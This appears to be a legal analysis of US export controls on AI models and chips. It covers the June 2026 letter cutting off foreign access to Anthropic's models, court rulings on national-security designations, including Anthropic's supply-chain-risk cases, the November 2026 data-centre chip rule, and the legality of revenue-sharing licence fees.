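Controls on weights are legally safer than controls on model access, mainly because something identifiable moves from one person to another. A court would not have to extend the meaning of "export" to cover a file sent to Germany, and would have to extend it only slightly to cover a file shown to a foreign engineer. BIS also controlled weights through a published rule with a numerical threshold, and it asked for comments. The letter to Anthropic had none of these features, although ECRA says that export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

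The legal basis for export controls on weights is still not completely secure. No court has ruled on 4E091, because BIS never enforced it. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

BIS can write a new rule quickly by using 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. In January 2020 it used the category for software that helps neural networks recognise objects in satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models too, once the government can say which technical features concern it. Listing models this way would give every developer the same published standard and give control of weights a fairly solid legal basis. It would not settle whether giving someone access to a model is an export, because listing an item does not change what counts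 as exporting it.

When weights are stored abroad, BIS could control access indirectly by licensing the transfer of the weights on condition that the foreign data centre screens its users. But the leading American companies usually serve foreign customers from models that never leave the United States. BIS could not use this method for that kind of access, and its legal claim over it is the weakest.

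### What allied users learned

The order made no exception for allies, and foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, American organisations and their foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5, but foreign organisations had to wait. The order treated allies less favourably than the Diffusion Rule did, which the same administration had abandoned as too burdensome.

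Some foreign users may turn to open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. Lawfare reported that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that users anywhere could download it. Z.ai must have been preparing the model well before the letter, so the timing is better evidence of its marketing than of demand. But the advantage it advertised is real, because the US government cannot switch off a copy of the weights that a company in Brazil or Japan already has.

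An ally that relies on American models could ask for a promise of notice before new export controls, or for an exemption for its hospitals and public services. A political declaration could not legally bind the Commerce Department to such a promise, and a contract with Anthropic would not help much, since the company cannot commit to providing access that American law prohibits.

Foreign customers may also be more vulnerable to a future order. In June, Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well because it could not tell which users were foreign, so many American businesses had a reason to want the order lifted. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only them, and the government would hear far fewer complaints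 from its own voters.

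## How closely do US courts review national security decisions about AI?

US courts look fairly closely at whether Congress gave officials the power they used, but they seldom second-guess officials' judgment that something endangers national security. Export controls get less review than most government decisions because Congress exempted them from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge a federal agency.

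Between 7 August and 25 September 2026, federal judges ruled in five challenges to Pentagon labels that mark a company as a supply chain risk or as part of China's military. The government won outright in only one. None involved export controls, so some arguments that worked against the Pentagon would not work against BIS.

### What the export control statute rules out

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Anyone harmed by an agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside because it breaks the law, lacks evidence or makes no sense. ECRA, the export control statute, exempts functions under it from these provisions. BIS can therefore adopt a binding rule before reading any comments, and a company cannot sue just because BIS explained the rule badly. A company that BIS wants to fine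 still gets a hearing.

The exemption does not mention constitutional claims, and courts do not assume that Congress meant to bar them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could not challenge the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still argue that it violated the Constitution.

A company can also argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers in its statute, but this claim is very hard to win. In 2020 BIS restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow restrictions on human rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that such a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, which Changji Esquel could not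 do. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

This standard would have hurt a challenge to the June 2026 letter that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. The letter treated access as an export, which was a doubtful reading of the law but not necessarily a plain violation of it. A challenger would probably have done better to attack the government's procedure. ECRA requires public comment on emerging technologies, and a court could find that requirement clear and mandatory even though BIS is exempt from the general rules on comments.

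Lawyers who study the field expect the government to win most of these cases. Cremean (2025) concludes in *AI Export Controls* that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions, and points out that Congress deliberately wrote ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

### Who decides what the statute means?

For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently.

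A challenger to controls on model access would use *Loper Bright* to argue that a judge, rather than BIS, should decide whether answering a prompt "releases" technology. BIS's earlier advice that cloud services were not exports would also weaken BIS's case.

But in *Loper Bright*, the Court relied heavily on the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, including a section that ECRA makes inapplicable. A challenger could reply that the Court also relied on the constitutional role of judges, which Congress cannot remove in one field. Even if that reply succeeded, the challenger would still have to prove a plain violation. The Court also accepted that Congress may leave a choice to an agency, and ECRA leaves BIS many choices about which items threaten national security.

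The major questions doctrine may help a challenger more. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Judges are especially sceptical when an agency finds a new power in an old statute. If BIS claimed the power to decide which foreigners may use any American AI model, that power would be both very large and very new.

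### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on most of the world. The government relied on a provision that lets the president "regulate" imports.

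Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. When Congress had delegated tariff power in other statutes, it had done so explicitly and usually with limits. No earlier president had used the emergency act to impose tariffs in the nearly fifty years since it was passed.

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion. The Court has therefore not settled whether the doctrine applies to security measures such as export controls.

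The ruling shows that an emergency does not stop the Court from enforcing a statute's limits, even when the president says the stakes are enormous. But it helps AI companies less than it helped importers, partly because the Court had a particular reason to protect Congress's constitutional power to tax. ECRA authorises export controls, and the emergency act also expressly covers exports, so the ruling is more useful against controls on access than against controls on weights.

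The importers also had to wait ten months for the Court to rule after they sued in April 2025, and they paid the tariffs in the meantime. On the day they won, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a different statute.

### Are model weights speech?

An AI developer challenging an export control on constitutional grounds would most likely argue that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

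The government told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he needed no licence to export a book containing encryption source code, but it refused to let him export the same code on a disk. A federal judge in Washington upheld the refusal in 1996. The judge was willing to assume that the code was speech but found that the government wanted to control what the disk could do, not suppress ideas.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success in 1999, when a federal appeals court in California ruled that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It held that the government therefore could not require him to get a licence, which officials could refuse at their discretion, before publishing his code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, so it is not binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code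 is protected speech, but added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which people write and other people can read. A computer produces weights during training, and nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers. In that respect, weights resemble object code.

Defenders of open publication can answer that researchers learn from weights by running them, altering them and looking for structure inside them. The judges in *Junger* also observed that musical scores are protected even though most people cannot read them. This argument is persuasive for an academic group that publishes its weights for others to study, but much weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells answers. Such a company is not trying to communicate its weights, and an order to keep them in the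 country only requires it to be more secretive, which it already prefers.

A model's answers look more like speech, and Americans have a right to receive speech as well as produce it. But a licence requirement for foreign customers would not stop Americans from reading those answers unless the company had to block everyone's access, as happened in June.

### Informational materials and the TikTok cases

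Congress has given some of the same protection by statute. The emergency powers act protects "informational materials" from presidential restrictions, including books, films, news and similar things in any format. Harvard Law Review notes that export control law has no equivalent, although that law's exemption for published material also reflects First Amendment values.

Two federal judges used this limit in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. They reasoned that users' videos were informational materials and that banning the app would restrict them indirectly. A customer of an AI company could make the same argument about a model's answers. The government has a good reply, because the Treasury reads the protection as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answers afterwards.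 Weights exist beforehand, so they would pass that test, but a court might decide they are a tool rather than information.

When Congress itself acted against TikTok, the company lost in court. A 2024 statute barred TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. In *TikTok v. Garland*, on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a moderate level of scrutiny, because the government's main reason, stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. The Court gave substantial deference to the government's prediction that China might collect this data, and did not require proof that it already had.

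*TikTok v. Garland* makes it harder for a developer to defeat a carefully written control on weights under the First Amendment. The government could argue that it is restricting the weights because whoever obtains them could use them for hacking or weapons design, regardless of the ideas they contain, and a court would probably accept that prediction. The case is less useful for defending a letter from the Commerce Department, because the justices were reviewing a statute that Congress had passed after long debate, about a company under a foreign adversary's control, and they stressed that their decision was narrow. Trump then declined to enforce the statute for about a year while the parties arranged a sale.

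### Two courts on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to US defence agencies on terms that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

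The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
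| Risk the statute covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had notice | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

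In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's evidence as slim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were very close to a deal.

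To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and Lin found that it had not proved this. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage and does not fit a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. Hegseth had not explained, as the statute requires, why milder measures would fail. The government also conceded that he had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that even maximum deference could not justify a designation with no articulable basis. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

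The D.C. Circuit had shown caution in April by refusing to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

The D.C. Circuit's final ruling against Anthropic was two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 statute as covering anyone who might manipulate a product and so deny its use, even for a noble reason. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones.

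Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" in the statute to mean something deceptive, because it is listed alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts also disagreed about the facts. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its public views.

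The timing offers some support for both courts' explanations. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which suggests that the contract dispute was decisive. But the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, which suggests that the publicity was decisive. Lin's explanation better fits the breadth of the February orders, since a customer who merely dislikes a contract term doesn't need to stop other companies from dealing with the supplier. The exclusion at issue in the D.C. Circuit was narrower, and Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms could more plausibly explain it.

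Henderson's reading of the statute is more persuasive than the majority's. Every developer alters its model's behaviour through training, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. If ordinary training counts as manipulation, the definition barely limits whom the Secretary can exclude. If a developer agreed to restrict military uses of its model as part of an international commitment, the Pentagon could treat that as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading.

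Lin's ruling did not lift the other designation. The government had told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two were distinct agency actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). An agency with several statutes available may need only one to hold up in court, as Trump's replacement tariff also showed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

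### Three Chinese companies and the Pentagon's list

Congress also requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Companies on the list cannot get Pentagon contracts, and the label damages their reputations. Three of them had at least some success in court in August 2026.

The Pentagon had to find, among other things, that the drone maker DJI contributes to China's defence industry. It blacked out the entire explanation for that finding in its report, leaving only the heading. The lower court relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers and evidence from other parts of the report. On 14 August, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that this was not allowed. Judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the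 agency gave, because otherwise they would be making the decision themselves.

DJI stayed on the list. The panel sent the case back so the lower court could read the secret explanation, which may turn out to be adequate. Once an agency has given a reason, it does not need much evidence to support it. The panel upheld another finding, that DJI receives help from the Chinese state, largely on the basis of a news article about benefits available to 1,636 recognised technology centres. The article did not explicitly say that DJI had received those benefits, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer it.

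Four days later, the same judge wrote the opinion in a case brought by Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the panel held that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's constitutional right to due process by listing it without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. To skip these steps, the government needed a specific reason why giving Hesai advance notice would cause harm, not just a general appeal to national security. It had no such reason, especially since Hesai was already on the list.

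DJI had lost on due process because it argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business, which was implausible for the world's leading drone maker. It was enough for Hesai to argue that the label took away its legal right to compete for government contracts.

The third company, the drug-services firm WuXi AppTec, won a preliminary injunction on 7 August. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it.

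DJI and WuXi relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and a company fighting an export control could not do the same because ECRA exempts those controls from the Act. It could still use Hesai's argument, which rests on the Constitution. But it would have to show that BIS had damaged its reputation as well as its legal position, which is difficult if BIS has written to it privately. The government could also claim urgency. The same court rejected that claim in Hesai's case but accepted it in Anthropic's five weeks later.

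### When the government backs down first

The government can often make a case moot by withdrawing the challenged order, and the court then dismisses the case without ruling on whether the order was legal.

The government cannot always end a case this way. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), it had taken a man off its no-fly list during his lawsuit and promised not to relist him based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court found that promise too weak to end the case. Lin likewise rejected the suggestion that Anthropic no longer needed an injunction, because the government was still defending its actions and would not agree to a ban on repeating them. The DJI and Hesai cases also survived when the Pentagon published a new list in June 2026, partly because the old listings might still be hurting the companies' reputations.

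Arguments like these work best for a challenger with the money and patience to keep litigating. Many cases about new technology have ended before courts settled the legal questions. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel could rehear Bernstein's case, and a judge dismissed what was left of it in 2003. President Biden revoked the first TikTok orders in June 2021 while the government's appeals were pending, so no appeals court decided whether an app full of users' videos counts as informational material. The dispute over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic may end the same way unless Legion, the customer that sued over it, can keep its case going.

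Higher courts also often erase a lower court's ruling if the case becomes moot during an appeal. A company can therefore win, see the government withdraw the order, and have no precedent to use against the next one. This gives officials an incentive to defend their strongest orders and drop their weakest.

### Why foreign users have little protection

In the Schrems cases, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether Europeans' rights were protected in another country. An American court reviewing an AI arrangement would usually ask instead whether an official had the power to act. The tariff ruling, for example, was about the division of power between Congress and the president, so the importers' case would have been no stronger if the tariffs had harmed foreign exporters more.

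One reason is that people outside the United States generally cannot rely on the US Constitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations working abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when closely tied to American ones. ECRA also gives foreign customers no right to American technology. The Act directs officials to consider how controls affect the American economy and security, but a Japanese hospital that loses access to a model cannot sue under it to regain access.

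Hesai, a Chinese company, is a partial exception. An American court protected its constitutional rights, but the company does business in the United States and won only the right to a fair procedure. The Pentagon may list it again after hearing its side.

An American judge is therefore unlikely to annul an AI arrangement because a partner country protects people badly, which is why the first two data frameworks were struck down in Europe. A judge is just as unlikely to help the partner's citizens if the US government cuts them off. Their best chance is that an American company or customer suffers the same loss and sues, as Legion did in June 2026.

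## How stable are promises of access to chips and computing power?

Promises of access to American chips have been unstable, and courts have caused almost none of that instability. In less than two years the US government adopted a worldwide licensing system, disowned it, made separate deals with favoured buyers, and imposed new licence requirements on five countries that it does not treat as adversaries. A foreign buyer's strongest protection is a licence that BIS has already granted, but BIS can revoke it without notice.

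### The Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and eighteen allied countries could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could get hardly any. Every other country, from Switzerland to Indonesia, had a quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that BIS had vetted could buy more.

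The quotas gave foreign governments a reason to cooperate, because a country could double its quota by signing an arrangement that brought its export controls and technology security closer to American standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as supplying advanced models and large groups of chips to buyers and countries that accepted security conditions. According to a law firm's alert on JD Supra, one licence exception required a written certification, and BIS had to receive it before the first shipment if the chips added up to more than about 16,000 H100s.

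The bargain never took effect, because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, objecting that it had reduced dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. No court ever considered it.

BIS's delay in formally repealing the Diffusion Rule made it unclear whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its branches in other countries. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that BIS had to clarify that the requirement had survived. BIS did so on 31 May 2026, a year after disowning the Diffusion Rule, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also let data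 centres that had received chips without a valid licence keep using them until further notice.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking questions.

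Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 760 H100s, well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale use. BIS counts several data centres together if they are networked to work as one. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see in online shops or on social networks.

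The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up somewhere else. All five were in the middle group under the Diffusion Rule. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

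Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this second licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips while a Malaysian competitor must wait for BIS to decide on its licence application, even if it has no Chinese customers.

| Situation | Does the November 2026 rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Chips go to a Malaysian-owned data centre with only local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
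| Chips go to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with only local customers | No, if the exporter reports the transaction |
| Chips go to a French data centre that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the use |
| A data centre in Thailand that already has its chips starts renting 1,000 H100s to the same developer | Yes, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer |
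| The developer rents the chips from a data centre in Virginia | Apparently not, because no chip leaves the United States |

BIS brought the rule into force without first asking for comments. It cited ECRA as its authority for doing so, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

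BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. A country's access to chips may therefore depend on how well its government polices private data centres.

### Why BIS regulated the chips and not the connection

In an earlier 2026 chip rule, BIS named section 1753 of ECRA, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the specific source of its power. It describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy these chips and could avoid that requirement by renting them.

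*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier advice on cloud services without overturning it. A Chinese customer who logs in to a data centre in France still does not export anything. The licence covers the chips' delivery to France, and the customer matters only because BIS considers how the data centre will use the chips.

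BIS has restricted exports based on their end use for decades. For example, a company may need a licence to sell ordinary machine tools to a buyer that will use them to make missiles. The chip rule therefore has a much better legal basis than the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which depended on treating access to a model as an export.

A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived is a harder case, because nothing crosses a border. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, which ECRA defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The operator could argue that it is still the end user and that its business is still renting out computing power. If every new tenant were a new end user, BIS should arguably have been requiring licences long before 2026. But a challenger would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers,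 and BIS's reading is at least reasonable.

BIS's position is weakest against data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule, because they have neither received new chips nor changed how they use their existing ones. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. However, BIS may not need to win the argument, because a data centre that expects to buy another generation of American chips will probably apply for the licence whether or not a court would require it to.

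The drafting of the rule was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is probably not a legal defect, since ECRA gives the power to the president, who can choose which officials draft the rule. But it should worry a foreign government that has negotiated chip access only with Commerce.

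### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. According to Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, the bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers, and punish violations. BIS could then also regulate a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because its control would no longer depend on the delivery of the chips.

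IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank policy brief, cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent.

The House bill defines remote access as any foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, and it would let BIS decide which countries, items and uses to restrict. The Senate bill, S. 3519, covers only users connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. A Brazilian or Singaporean company would therefore be safer under the Senate bill unless it had ties to one of those four countries.

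IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow and recommends that it cover managed cloud services too, because a developer could train a model on one instead of renting the underlying machines. It also notes that the House definition seems broad enough to include finished software that people use online, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. If so, Congress would give the Commerce Department a power that it lacked, or at least could not clearly identify, when it wrote to Anthropic in June.

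The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm gave it a meaningful chance of passing, alone or as part of the annual defence bill, although an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. It had apparently not become law by early December. Unless it passes before the new Congress sits in January, its sponsors will have to start again. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, because the rule already covers the third-country data centres that had caused the most concern.

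### Chip promises in trade agreements

Of the five countries newly subject to licensing, Singapore had the best legal protection on paper. Its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, generally prohibits both countries from restricting exports to each other. But it lets each country take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Singapore could ask for an arbitration panel, but the panel would find it difficult to reject an American security judgment under that wording. A Singaporean data centre could not sue under the agreement in an American court, because the US statute implementing it bars private claims.

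All five countries also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export licensing but again contain a security exception. WTO panels have held that they can review how a government uses that exception, while the United States insists they cannot. If the United States lost, it could keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022 and has not obtained a ruling.

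Malaysia's experience is more discouraging. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips, to address American worries about smuggling. In October it signed a trade agreement in which it promised to cooperate on export controls and to stop its companies from undermining American ones. In return, the United States mainly agreed to limit tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled that those powers did not allow tariffs. In November 2026 BIS put Malaysia on its new list. Indonesia and Thailand had also agreed to cooperate on export controls in joint statements with the United States in 2025.

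BIS could fairly answer that it never promised these countries unrestricted supplies. Cooperation on export controls may well include accepting stricter ones, particularly if smugglers are still active. Malaysia's complaint, that it took on duties without getting reliable access in return, would be political.

The August 2025 joint statement between the European Union and the United States contains a rare passage on chips. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. The United States therefore promised only to try, and the statement did not create a tribunal to decide whether it had.

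### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated directly over chips. Trump announced an AI partnership with the Emirates in May 2025, the same week BIS disowned the Diffusion Rule. The plan included a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own.

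Press reports at the time described a plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of its yearly share under the reported plan. It authorised the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Saudi Arabia had just signed a memorandum with the United States that promised it access to American AI systems in return for protecting the technology.

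Chip purchases under these deals still require a licence. Both countries belong to a group that needed one before the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored that requirement. The promises are therefore about how BIS will use its discretion over licence applications. If BIS refused one, G42 could not sue in an American court to get its chips under the partnership.

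| Text | What the United States undertook | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade agreement with Singapore | Not to restrict exports, unless it considers this necessary for its security | Singapore, before an arbitration panel |
| 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia | Mainly to limit tariffs; most duties on export controls fall on Malaysia | The two governments, by negotiation or retaliation |
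| 2025 joint statement with the EU | To try to facilitate chip exports once the EU has matching security requirements | No court or tribunal |
| 2025 partnership with the Emirates | To support a computing campus and chip sales, subject to security conditions | No court or tribunal |
| 2025 memorandum with Saudi Arabia | To give access to American AI systems, subject to protections | No court or tribunal |
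| BIS export licence | To permit particular shipments on stated conditions | The licence holder, but with few remedies if BIS revokes it |

The Gulf states have leverage outside court because they can slow their investments in the United States if chips do not arrive. This leverage may protect them better than a legal clause as long as the American government wants the money. Thailand and Indonesia have much less to withhold. Even for the Gulf states, a later president might care less about their investment or more about Chinese access to their data centres.

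China obtained a change to the regulations themselves, which American partners mostly did not. In September 2025, BIS expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover many of their affiliates. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025) reports that BIS suspended this expansion from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal. During the suspension, exporters could rely on the text of the regulations instead of guessing how officials would treat a political promise. But BIS could have ended the suspension early by issuing another rule, and China could not have stopped that in an American court.

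### Can the government charge for a licence?

US policy on chip sales to China has also changed repeatedly. The Trump administration restricted more chips in April 2025 and relaxed some controls in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming it would refuse certain license applications, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). In between, the government began asking for a share of the proceeds from sales.

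In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

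The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this ban strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a harbour tax as applied to exports, because the tax was a percentage of the cargo's value. A fee would have been allowed if it reflected how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same problem, since BIS's work on an application does not increase with the price of the chips.

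ECRA separately prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, and that they paid on completed sales rather than on applications. The first argument is weak, because a company that cannot sell without a licence has little real choice. The second is a more plausible reading of the statute, but it would let BIS avoid the ban by collecting the money later.

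The government had a better answer to the constitutional objection in 2025, because chips that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China are not exported from an American state. In January 2026 it began routing the chips through the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licences for H200-class chips available case by case and required independent testing in the United States before export. A presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on the same chips when they enter the country, so the government now collects an import tariff instead of a share of export revenue.

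Lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that critics think it violates ECRA's ban on fees, while supporters consider it a lawful tariff under national security powers. The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court allowed fees on imported oil under that section in 1976, and its February 2026 ruling against the emergency tariffs concerned a different statute.

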